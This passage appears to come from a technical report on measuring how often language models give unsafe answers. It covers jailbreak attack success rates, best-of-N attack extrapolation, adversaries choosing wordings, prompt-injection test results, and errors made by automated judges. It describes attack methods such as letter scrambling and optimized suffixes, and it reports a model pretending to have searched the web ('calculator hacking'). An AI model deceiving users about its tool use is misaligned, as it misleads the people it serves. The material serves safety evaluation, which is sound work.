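Choosing wordings cleverly doesn't help in the worst case either. Suppose that all wordings are equally likely and that a share $r$ of them, scattered at random, fail. Each new wording then has a probability of about $r$ of failing, however the tester picks it, and the probability of finding a failure in $n$ tries is at most about $nr$. Real failures are probably not scattered like this. If failing wordings have failing neighbors, or if a score rises as the model gets closer to failing, a search can do much better than random draws. Splitting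 and extrapolation rely on these structural assumptions, which a test that finds no failures can't confirm.

Prior knowledge is another way around the limit. Suppose experience with similar models suggests a 90% chance that the rate is $10^{-7}$ and a 10% chance that it is $10^{-4}$. After 10,000 safe responses, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 4%, leaving a 96% chance that the rate is $10^{-7}$, which is a thousandth of $1/n$. But most of that confidence comes from the prior, and someone with a different prior would reach a different conclusion from the same data.

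Access to the model's internals removes only part of the problem of bounding an average over wordings. If a perfect verifier gave the exact rate for any wording and returned zero for 300 wordings drawn from $D$, up to about 1% of the remaining wordings could still fail every time, so the 95% upper limit on $\mu$ would be 1%. Lowering it to $10^{-6}$ would take three million wordings, or a reason to believe that the untested wordings behave like the tested ones.

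## Red-teaming statistics and adversaries who choose the wording

The average rate, $\mu$, applies to people whose wordings follow the reference distribution, $D$. Someone determined to get an unsafe answer instead chooses wordings that seem likely to work, changes them after a refusal and tries again. Red teams, which are people or programs that attack a model to find its failures, imitate such users. They usually summarize their results as an attack success rate.

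### Two reports of a 10% success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. ASR@$N$ gives the attacker $N$ tries at each request and counts the request as broken if any try succeeds. Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that one try at request $i$ succeeds. If a test covers $K$ requests and the tries are independent, its expected result is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\bigr].$$

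When the attacker writes a new text for every try, $\theta_i$ is the mean of $e(x)$, like $\mu$, but taken over this attacker's distribution of texts instead of $D$.

The same ASR can come from very different tests. Here are two invented reports.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 requests for insults | 100 requests for help with weapons |
| Attacker | None (original wordings) | A program that rewrites each request |
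| Tries per request | 1 | 100 |
| Judge | Flags partial answers | Flags only complete, usable instructions |
| Requests broken | 10 | 10 |

Both reports give an ASR of 10%. In Report A, one ordinary response in ten is unsafe, but the harm is slight and some of the flagged responses are only partial answers. The failures in Report B are much more serious, but the ASR doesn't show how often they happen. The average success rate per try could be about 0.1%, if all 100 requests are equally easy to break, or 10%, if ten requests break on every try and the other 90 never do. Report B also doesn't show how the model responds to people who ask without the rewriting program.

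Report A has a similar gap, because its 10% failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread across requests. If every request fails 10% of the time, nearly all of them would fail at least once in 100 tries. If ten requests always fail and the rest never do, ASR@100 would still be 10%. The exact binomial interval for 10 out of 100 is 4.9% to 17.6%, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for a different attacker, judge or number of tries.

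### What a red team finds

Red teams find failures far faster than random sampling. In the earlier example of 10,000 wordings, plain Monte Carlo needs about 48,000 responses on average to produce one failure, while a red-teamer who guesses the worst wording needs about five. The team then has a wording and a response that developers can study, train against and keep as a test for later models.

A red team that finds a failure doesn't learn how likely it is in use. A wording that fails 20% of the time adds $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to the average rate if one user in 10,000 would write it, and $2 \times 10^{-11}$ if one in ten billion would. The attack succeeds equally often in both cases. According to Eshra and colleagues, automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are under an independently chosen distribution of prompts. Importance sampling also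 shifts the distribution toward failures, but it records the size of the shift and corrects for it.

If 3,000 independent tries by one attacker all fail, the rule of three limits that attacker's success rate to about 0.1% per try. This limit doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker, who would write different texts.

### What developers publish

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. One of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses difficult conversations from real traffic, chosen because existing models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set don't represent average traffic.

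A second test measures refusal rates, with 95% confidence intervals, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacking models wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do worse on them than on fresh attacks. Comparing Astra with those models therefore exaggerates the improvement, much as picking the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the effect of rewording. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to train Astra, which guards against the separate problem that Astra might have learned to resist only familiar attacks.

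In a third test, attackers adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all $n$ allowed attempts, so its score is $1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n$. The jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production, so the whole system should fail less often than the model alone.

Anthropic's system cards include tests with a single harmful request and a single response. The *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, on English prompts. If the margin is a 95% interval for independent trials, it corresponds to about 5,600 responses. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card, gives 97.84%.

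The next table restates some of these results as failure rates. It also includes a figure from OpenAI's *path to astra*, which reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks.

| Model | Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | One harmful request, one response | 1.24% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One harmful request, one response | 2.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | 8.5% |
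| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden instructions, OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden instructions, at least one success in 15 tries | 8.5% |

The last two rows concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. The security company Gray Swan ran the test in the last row, which used 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had a failure rate of 27.0% in the same test and 41% on the cybersecurity jailbreaks.

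The two 8.5% figures are a real example of the problem with the invented reports. One is the share of jailbreak requests that Astra didn't refuse. The other is the chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeds. That implies an average success rate per try between about 0.6% (if all the scenarios are equally easy to break) and 8.5% (if a few always break and the rest never do).

Some published results are given in words rather than numbers. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests as high. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to such requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", and that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the results. A rate measured without those instructions therefore doesn't apply to people who use the model on claude.ai.

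These tests vary the request, the attack or the conversation. None of them draws many paraphrases of one request from a stated distribution, so their failure rates do not estimate $\mu$ for any request. The rates they measure are also around 1%, which a few thousand responses are enough to estimate.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has also tried to measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove identifying information, cut each conversation off at a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. A grading model labels each response for misbehavior. The share of responses with a given label is the predicted rate of that misbehavior after release. The same grader later labels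 real traffic to check the prediction.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehavior, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the results.

For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts cover only disallowed content. For disallowed content categories, predictions from the simulation were correct 92% of the time and those from the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. This is a serious weakness in tests built from past failures, since readers of system cards mostly want to know whether a new model is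 safer than the last.

The forecasts of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five, but a simple forecast of no change was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in eight of 11 cases.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with real traffic. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the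 software, using an earlier model's conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to base $D$ on real messages, because it suggests that past users are a fair guide to future ones. But these are averages over a very wide range of conversations, and ordinary users have little reason to change how they write when a new model arrives. Attackers do have a reason, because they wrote their logged messages to get past the old model.

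The simulation is plain Monte Carlo over conversations, so it can easily miss rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs in one conversation out of ten million is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003%, which is also the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 conversations without a failure. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for the bias, which is a form of importance sampling.

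Estimating the rate for one harmful request is even harder. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the request, 1.3 million conversations contain about 13 wordings of it. If the model gives one response to each wording and all of them are safe, the 95% upper limit on $\mu$ is about 21%.

Outside researchers can do a weaker version of the simulation with public data. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. Developers can also apply the method to agents. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found about 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behavior than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

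### From 100 tries to 1,000

An attacker can make more attempts than a red team can. Earlier studies of best-of-$N$ attacks, in which the attacker tries $N$ variations and needs only one success, found that success rates keep rising as $N$ grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents SABER, a method for predicting this rise from a small test.

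The method assumes that the success probabilities $\theta_i$ of different requests follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution gives the expected share of requests that survive $N$ tries:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

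Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and the approximation holds for large $N$. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how fast the remaining requests give way. Ten times as many tries leave 10% of them unbroken if $\alpha = 1$ and 40% if $\alpha = 0.4$. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and associates a small $\alpha$ with a rapid rise in risk.)

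To estimate the parameters, the tester makes $n$ tries at each request and counts the successes, $k_i$. Averaging the binomial probability of that count over the beta distribution gives the beta-binomial probability

$$\Pr(k_i) = \binom{n}{k_i}\frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\;n-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)},$$

and the tester chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable. The most accurate version of the method then starts from the measured ASR@$n$ and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

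$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 80% of requests break within 100 tries and $\alpha = 0.4$, the forecast for 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 92%.

The experiments used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with three attackers, two judges and two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B). One attacker randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals, one adds a suffix written by a trained model, and one rewrites the prompt using known persuasion and disguise strategies. None of them writes ordinary paraphrases. The true values came from 10,000 tries per request, and SABER predicted ASR@1000 from 100 tries.

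SABER's mean error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for ASR@$N$ instead gave an error of 12.04 points. This simpler method treats any request with no success in 100 tries as unbreakable. For the scrambling attack on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

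The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, scrambling succeeded less often than the added suffix on a single try but overtook it at 15 tries. A benchmark that reported only ASR@1 would have ranked the two incorrectly for an attacker willing to try 15 times.

### Where the beta distribution can fail

The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, narrowly failed in one and clearly failed in two. The paper attributes the poor fits to borderline test results or to an excess of requests with success rates near 0 or 1, whose distribution may have two peaks. The forecasts for the two clear failures were still good, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points. The largest error, about 6 points, was in the combination that narrowly failed.

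Requests that never break are a bigger problem for long forecasts. A beta distribution gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so the formula predicts that every request will break eventually. In the worked example, it predicts 99.5% after a million tries. If the 20% of requests that survived the first 100 tries can't break, the true figure remains 80%. The paper offers an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests never break. It multiplies the original forecast by $1-\pi$, so ASR@$N$ levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of 100%.

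But 100 tries can hardly distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of $10^{-5}$, which would also produce no successes 99.9% of the time. The estimate of $\pi$ would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the beta distribution near zero, where there is little data to check it.

The experiments also stay far from rare events. The fitted distributions imply average success rates between about 3% and 68% per try, and the main forecasts cover a tenfold increase in the number of tries. SABER is good evidence that a tester can save effort when attacks often work, but it hasn't been tried on a model that resists nearly every attack.

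In principle, a tester could fit a beta distribution to the wordings of one request instead of to many requests. But if a tester drew 1,000 of the 10,000 wordings in the example and sampled 100 responses to each, about 82% of such tests would contain no failures and so provide nothing to fit.

### If an adversary favors some wordings

An estimate of $\mu$ for ordinary wordings does put a limit on some adversaries. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that an adversary sends the wording $x$, and let $M$ be a number such that $Q(x) \le M\,D(x)$ for every wording. In other words, the adversary makes no wording more than $M$ times as likely as the reference distribution does. The adversary's failure rate is then

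$$\mu_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; M\sum_x D(x)\,e(x) = M\mu .$$

The rate rises at most $M$-fold, however much the adversary knows about the model. The adversary does the most damage by using only the worst $1/M$ of the wordings, each $M$ times as often as under $D$. The table shows the results for the example with an average rate of $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and for a request whose wordings all have that same rate.

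| $M$ | Limit ($M\mu$) | Highest rate in the example | Highest rate if all wordings are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.021% | 0.021% | 0.0021% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0021% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 20% | 0.0021% |

An adversary who always sends the worst wording raises its probability from one in 10,000 to 1, so $M = 10{,}000$. The limit of 21% is close to the true rate of 20% because that wording accounts for 95% of the average rate. When all wordings are equally likely to produce an unsafe response, the adversary gains nothing by choosing, and the limit is much too high.

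$M$ is easiest to bound when the adversary draws $k$ wordings independently from $D$ and picks one. The adversary can pick a wording $x$ only if it is among the $k$ drawn, which happens with probability at most $k\,D(x)$, so $M$ is at most $k$. This holds however the adversary chooses, even if they send all $k$ wordings, read the replies and then send the most promising one again. With $k = 100$, that last message fails at most 0.21% of the time in the example. A forecast of the worst-wording rate could give a tighter limit, but unlike this bound, it would depend on the shape of the tail.

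The argument needs an upper limit on $\mu$, which a test can supply only at a stated confidence level. After $n$ safe responses to independent wordings from $D$, the rule of three gives $\mu \le 3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the adversary's rate is at most $3M/n$. To show that an adversary with $M = 1{,}000$ gets an unsafe answer at most 0.1% of the time, a tester would need three million safe responses.

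### Adversaries outside the limit

Real wordings are much less likely than one in 10,000. If a rewriter produces a particular text with probability $10^{-12}$, an adversary who always sends that text has $M = 10^{12}$. The limit is then informative only if $\mu$ is below $10^{-12}$, because otherwise it is at least 1.

If an adversary uses a text that $D$ never produces, no finite $M$ exists. For example, if $D$ contains only plain English paraphrases, a test based on it gives no limit on the failure rate for coded text, translations or a request with an optimized suffix. If an adversary uses such texts a share $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise respects the ratio $M$, the failure rate can be as high as $M\mu + \varepsilon$. When 1% of the adversary's texts are outside $D$, this limit is at least 1%, no matter how safe the ordinary wordings are.

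Adapting to replies also weakens the limit. Suppose an adversary builds a wording in five stages, using the model's replies to decide what to write next. If the adversary makes the chosen option at each stage ten times as likely as it would be under $D$, the ratio for the finished wording is $10^5$. For an average rate of $10^{-5}$, the limit is 100%. The adversary also learns from the replies which options to favor, so the true rate may come close to a high limit that a less informed adversary would never approach.

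Adaptive attacks often take place over several turns of one conversation, where each response depends on everything said so far. A distribution over single opening messages does not cover such conversations. A tester would need a distribution over whole conversations, including how users react to refusals, and an adversary would have far more opportunities to depart from it.

### A few adversaries among many users

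Most users aren't adversaries, so the rate for a whole population is a weighted average. If a share $\eta$ of the messages that make a request come from adversaries, the overall rate is

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = (1-\eta)\,\mu + \eta\,\mu_Q .$$

Wang and colleagues used a mixture of this kind in their test of SCARCE. In the example of 10,000 wordings, suppose ordinary users draw their wordings from $D$ and one message in 1,000 comes from an adversary who knows the worst wording. The overall rate is then about $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times the rate for ordinary users alone, and adversaries cause 90% of the failures. They would cause half the failures even if they sent only about one message in 9,500.

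A small adversarial share $\eta$ also lowers the limit on the overall rate, because the density ratio of the mixture is at most $1 + \eta(M-1)$. With $M = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the overall rate is at most 11 times $\mu$, while the limit for the adversaries alone is 10,000 times $\mu$.

The adversaries' share must be measured in messages rather than users, because adversaries may send many more messages than other people do. If one user in 1,000 is an adversary and sends 100 times as many messages as an ordinary user, adversaries send about 9% of all messages.

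A red team can estimate $\mu_Q$ if its attacks resemble those of real adversaries. The estimate should be the success rate per message. Suppose a red team reports an ASR@100 of 90% for requests that are all equally hard to break. Each try then succeeds about 2.3% of the time, so putting 90% into the formula would make the adversaries' contribution about 40 times too large.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* also adds ordinary traffic to its model. If a share $p_h$ of messages are harmful and all of them repeat one request, it replaces $N$ with $Np_h$ in the approximation for large $N$. A million messages with a harmful share of 0.1% then carry about the same risk as 1,000 tries. The paper also covers adversaries who pick a new request each time, but its formula for them leaves out $p_h$ and is correct only if $N$ counts harmful messages alone. With ordinary messages included, the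 chance of at least one failure should be

$$1-\left(1-p_h\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^N .$$

The adversarial share is hard to forecast because it can grow after release. In the example, if someone publishes the worst wording and 1% of the people making the request copy it, the overall rate rises to about 0.2%, roughly 100 times its earlier level, although the model hasn't changed.

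## Judge errors and the checking of estimates

Every estimator described so far assumes the judge's labels are correct. This does little harm when failures are common, but when they are rare, a judge that is right 99.9% of the time can be wrong about nearly all the failures it records.

### A floor under the measured rate

Suppose one response in 100,000 is unsafe. The judge flags 90% of the unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 (its false-positive rate). Of a million responses, ten are unsafe, and the judge flags nine of them, along with about 1,000 safe ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged responses are unsafe, and the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate.

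With sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, the judge flags a share

$$r = s\mu + f(1-\mu)$$

of the responses. If $\mu$ falls to zero, $r$ falls only to $f$. The judge would flag 0.1000% of the responses from a model that never failed, compared with 0.1009% in the example.

If both error rates are known, solving for $\mu$ gives the standard correction,

$$\mu = \frac{r-f}{s-f},$$

which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example it returns exactly $10^{-5}$. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so $r$ has to be very precise. A relative error of 10% would take about 1.2 billion responses, compared with 11 million for a judge with the same sensitivity and no false positives.

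In practice the tester also has to estimate $f$. Suppose people confirm that 10,000 responses are safe, and the judge flags ten of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for $f$ runs from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$. The lower limit gives a corrected rate of $5.9 \times 10^{-4}$, about 60 times too high, and the upper limit gives a negative rate. Any error in $f$ shifts the corrected rate by about 1.1 times as much, so the correction is useless unless the error in $f$ is much smaller than the rate being estimated. To estimate the rate to within 10% here, people would have to confirm that more than a billion responses are safe.

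Errors in the sensitivity matter much less, because they multiply the estimate instead of adding to it. If the true sensitivity is 0.8 and the tester assumes 0.9, the corrected rate is only 11% too low.

Having a person read the flagged responses works better than the correction. In the example, that means reading 1,009 responses to find nine unsafe ones. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity then gives about the right rate, with a relative error of about a third. The reader must also be accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add ten to the count and more than double it.

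### Large weights on false alarms

Importance sampling doesn't remove the floor, because it estimates the target model's average label whether or not the labels are correct. With this judge, it converges to 0.1009%.

Suppose half of the proposal's responses are unsafe, each with a weight of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The other half are ordinary refusals, which the target gives about twice as often as the proposal does, so each has a weight of about 2. In a run of 1,000 draws, the judge correctly flags about 450 unsafe responses, which add a total of $9 \times 10^{-6}$ to the estimate. If it also flags a single refusal, that refusal adds $2/1{,}000$, or 200 times the true rate.

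About 61% of such runs contain no flagged refusal and give an estimate close to the truth. With 10,000 draws, fewer than 1% of runs do. A tester who collects more data will therefore usually see a good estimate get worse.

The tester can use the weights to choose which responses to check. In a bad run, one response accounts for over 99% of the estimate, and a person can read that response in a minute. The tester shouldn't discard it unread, because a real failure of a kind that the proposal undersamples would also have a large weight.

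### How well judges agree

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the study of five surface forms, gives unusually full figures on its judge, a Claude model. One person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the study measured agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a response was unsafe, kappa was 0.86 overall, 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. The study describes this agreement as stable across languages, but with 55 to 75 responses in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

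A second judge, GPT-4o, labelled 250 responses, and the two judges agreed on 95.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. One judge flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19, which implies that both flagged only 14 of the same responses. Of the responses that one judge labelled safe, the other flagged 2 to 3%.

This is good agreement for a benchmark where 5 to 20% of responses are unsafe, but it can't support an estimate of $10^{-5}$. Even if all 185 human-labelled responses had been safe and the judge had flagged none, we could only conclude from the rule of three that its false-positive rate is below 1.6%. To show that the rate is below $10^{-5}$, the judge would have to check 300,000 safe responses without flagging any.

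Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but do not report an error rate for their own judge. The judge's instructions define a five-point scale on which the middle three grades mean partial help, which may be vague or incorrect. Their threshold of 0.75 appears to correspond to the fourth grade, so some responses they count as harmful may be of little use.

### Unusual wordings and altered models

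A judge's error rate can vary with the wording of the request. The judge used by Angell and colleagues reads the user's instruction along with the response, so a new wording could change the label of an identical response. In the surface-form study, the judge always compares the response with the original request, which removes this source of variation. It also makes the judge less likely to count a harmless answer as a failure when a rewrite has drifted toward a milder request.

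Searching for the worst wording makes judge errors a bigger problem. If the judge has a false-positive rate of $10^{-5}$ for most wordings and 1% for a few odd ones, a search for the highest measured rate will tend to select the odd ones. Agreement measured on typical wordings wouldn't reveal the higher false-positive rate on the odd ones.

A proposal model altered to comply more often may promise to help and then say nothing useful. Suppose the target gives such empty promises once in 10,000 responses, and the judge flags a third of them as unsafe. These false positives add $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to the estimate, more than three times the true rate in the example. A human check of a few hundred ordinary responses would probably include no empty promises, so the tester should also have people label a sample of the proposal model's responses, including some that the judge labeled safe.

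Comparing importance sampling with plain Monte Carlo doesn't test the judge if both use the same one, because the two estimates can agree closely even when both are wrong by the same amount.

### References that run out

Rare-event estimators are most useful at rates too low to check by ordinary sampling. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, the smallest reference rate above zero is $10^{-4}$, based on one unsafe response in 10,000. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$, a more than 200-fold difference.

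The comparison excludes requests with a reference rate of zero, which biases it near the bottom of the range. A request with a true rate of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of producing an unsafe response in 10,000 tries. If it does, it stays in the comparison with a reference rate of at least $10^{-4}$, and a perfectly accurate estimate looks at least ten times too low. Estimates below $10^{-6}$ were also raised to that value, which makes some errors look smaller. For example, when the reference rate is $10^{-4}$, an estimate of zero counts as only a hundredfold error.

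The references still provide evidence at higher rates. A request with 100 unsafe responses in 10,000 has a reference accurate to about 10%. If the estimate closely agrees with that reference, the proposal covers most of the kinds of failure that matter for that request. The same proposal may not cover the failures of a request whose rate is a million times lower.

The smallest nonzero estimate that Angell and colleagues report is $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$, for Phi-4 and the original wording of a request about demeaning someone because of their gender. The estimate is above zero, so the judge must have flagged at least one response from the proposal, and it is small because the flagged responses had tiny weights. By the same argument as for SCARCE's guarantee, a twentieth of the estimate, $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$, is a 95% lower bound on the rate at which the judge would flag Phi-4's responses to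 that wording.

There is no comparable upper bound on the rate. Phi-4 might fail once in a million tries in a way that the proposal rarely produces, and the estimate could miss those failures. The estimated rate is also far below any false-positive rate that anyone could plausibly establish for the judge. It implies that the judge flagged no ordinary refusal in that run, but the judge could still flag one in another. At the estimated rate, plain Monte Carlo would need 200 billion responses to expect a single failure.

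For the same wording, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, while one rewrite of that wording had an estimated rate of 0.14. The zero means only that the judge flagged none of the responses sampled from the proposal, so we can't conclude that Qwen is safer than Phi-4 on the original wording.

### What counts as a large error

Even with a reliable reference, the tester has to decide how to score the estimates. Squared error, $(\hat\mu-\mu)^2$, is unsuitable for a set of events with very different rates, because the same tenfold error counts 100 million times as much at a rate of $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. Dividing the error by $\mu$ before squaring fixes this but favors underestimates, such as those from the earlier estimator that always returns zero.

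Log error, $|\log_{10}(\hat\mu/\mu)|$, is the same for a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. When the tester is uncertain about the rate, minimizing log error can give the wrong estimate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-8}$. The expected number of failures depends on the mean, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but the estimate with the lowest expected squared log error is $10^{-6}$, which is 50 times lower. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because its average loss is smallest for the true mean.

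Wu and Hilton chose Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing, because it is proper and depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

$$L = \frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1 .$$

For a true rate of $10^{-5}$, a tenfold underestimate of $10^{-6}$ gives a ratio of true rate to estimate of 10 and a loss of $10 - 2.30 - 1 = 6.70$. A tenfold overestimate of $10^{-4}$ gives a ratio of 0.1 and a loss of $0.1 + 2.30 - 1 = 1.40$, so the loss from the underestimate is nearly five times as large. Even a thousandfold overestimate has a loss of 5.91, which is less than the loss from the tenfold underestimate.

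An estimate of zero again has an infinite loss, which is why Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. The Shifted-Power Bregman loss of Parulekar and Liu avoids the problem with a small constant, $\varepsilon$:

$$B = \int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t-\mu)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. Each loss is multiplied by $\mu^{\alpha-2}$ before averaging over events, so that a given relative error counts about the same at every rate. An optional extra factor gives more weight to the rarest events. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\alpha = 2$ gives Itakura–Saito loss exactly, and $\alpha = 1.5$ penalizes tenfold underestimates and tenfold overestimates equally. The suggested range of $\alpha$ for audits of catastrophic risks is 3 to 6.

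The table gives scores for three estimates of a true rate of $10^{-5}$. In the Shifted-Power Bregman rows, $\varepsilon$ is assumed to be negligible compared with the estimate, except in the last column.

| Score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Log error | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 | Infinite |
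| Shifted-Power Bregman, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2.96 | 2.96 | Finite, depends on $\varepsilon$ |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, $\alpha = 3$ | 40.5 | 0.405 | Finite, depends on $\varepsilon$ |

Yang and colleagues score an estimator by the 95th percentile of its log error over many repeated runs. Their target is a score of 1, which means that 95% of runs come within a factor of ten of the true rate. Their trained proposals averaged 1.17, or a factor of about 15, on 60 GPT-2 events with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, using 128 samples per estimate. They prefer this score to relative squared error because a few extreme overestimates can dominate the squared error, and a limited number of runs may include none of them.

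The percentile ignores the worst 5% of runs by design. In the earlier example of a proposal that neglects one of two kinds of failure, nearly every run gives $4 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. That scores 0.40, which is good for someone who wants the right order of magnitude. If the neglected kind made up 99% of the risk, the score would be 2, and anyone who knew the true rate would see the fault.

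### The same estimates in a different order

Parulekar and Liu used their loss to compare their own method, splitting among activations, with QLD, which recombines parts of activations. The events were single tokens after random strings, not unsafe responses to paraphrases. The table lists the average losses, which can be compared only between methods at the same $\alpha$.

| Model | QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Splitting, $\alpha = 1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha = 2$ | Splitting, $\alpha = 2$ |
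|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting has a lower average loss in the first pair of columns, though only slightly for the two-layer model. QLD has a much lower average loss in the second pair, because it tends to overestimate and $\alpha = 2$ penalizes underestimates more. A few very low estimates have a large effect on these averages. Hexadecimal strings, one of eight input distributions, account for 93% of splitting's average loss for the two-layer model at $\alpha = 2$.

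Noise in the reference rates also affects the comparison between methods. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences in the reference sample, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$. It still beat QLD on every model for tokens with 50 to 200 occurrences, which are rare but have reference rates accurate to within about 14%.

The two methods that search over inputs moved further in the rankings. Wu and Hilton ranked both above QLD on the same benchmark. In Parulekar and Liu's results without the fitted curve, both methods were far worse than QLD at either value of $\alpha$, largely because many of the methods' estimates were zero. The curve also corrects a consistent bias, so it removes much of the difference between a method whose estimates are reliably five times too high and one that is accurate. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed an error in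 the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The gap depends partly on $\varepsilon$, since the search methods' losses fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ increased.

A tester choosing a method for a safety decision will usually want a loss function that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The tester should choose this function before seeing the results, and report it along with the direction of each method's errors, because a method that scores well by overestimating is useful for caution but poor for deciding which of two models is safer.

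### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

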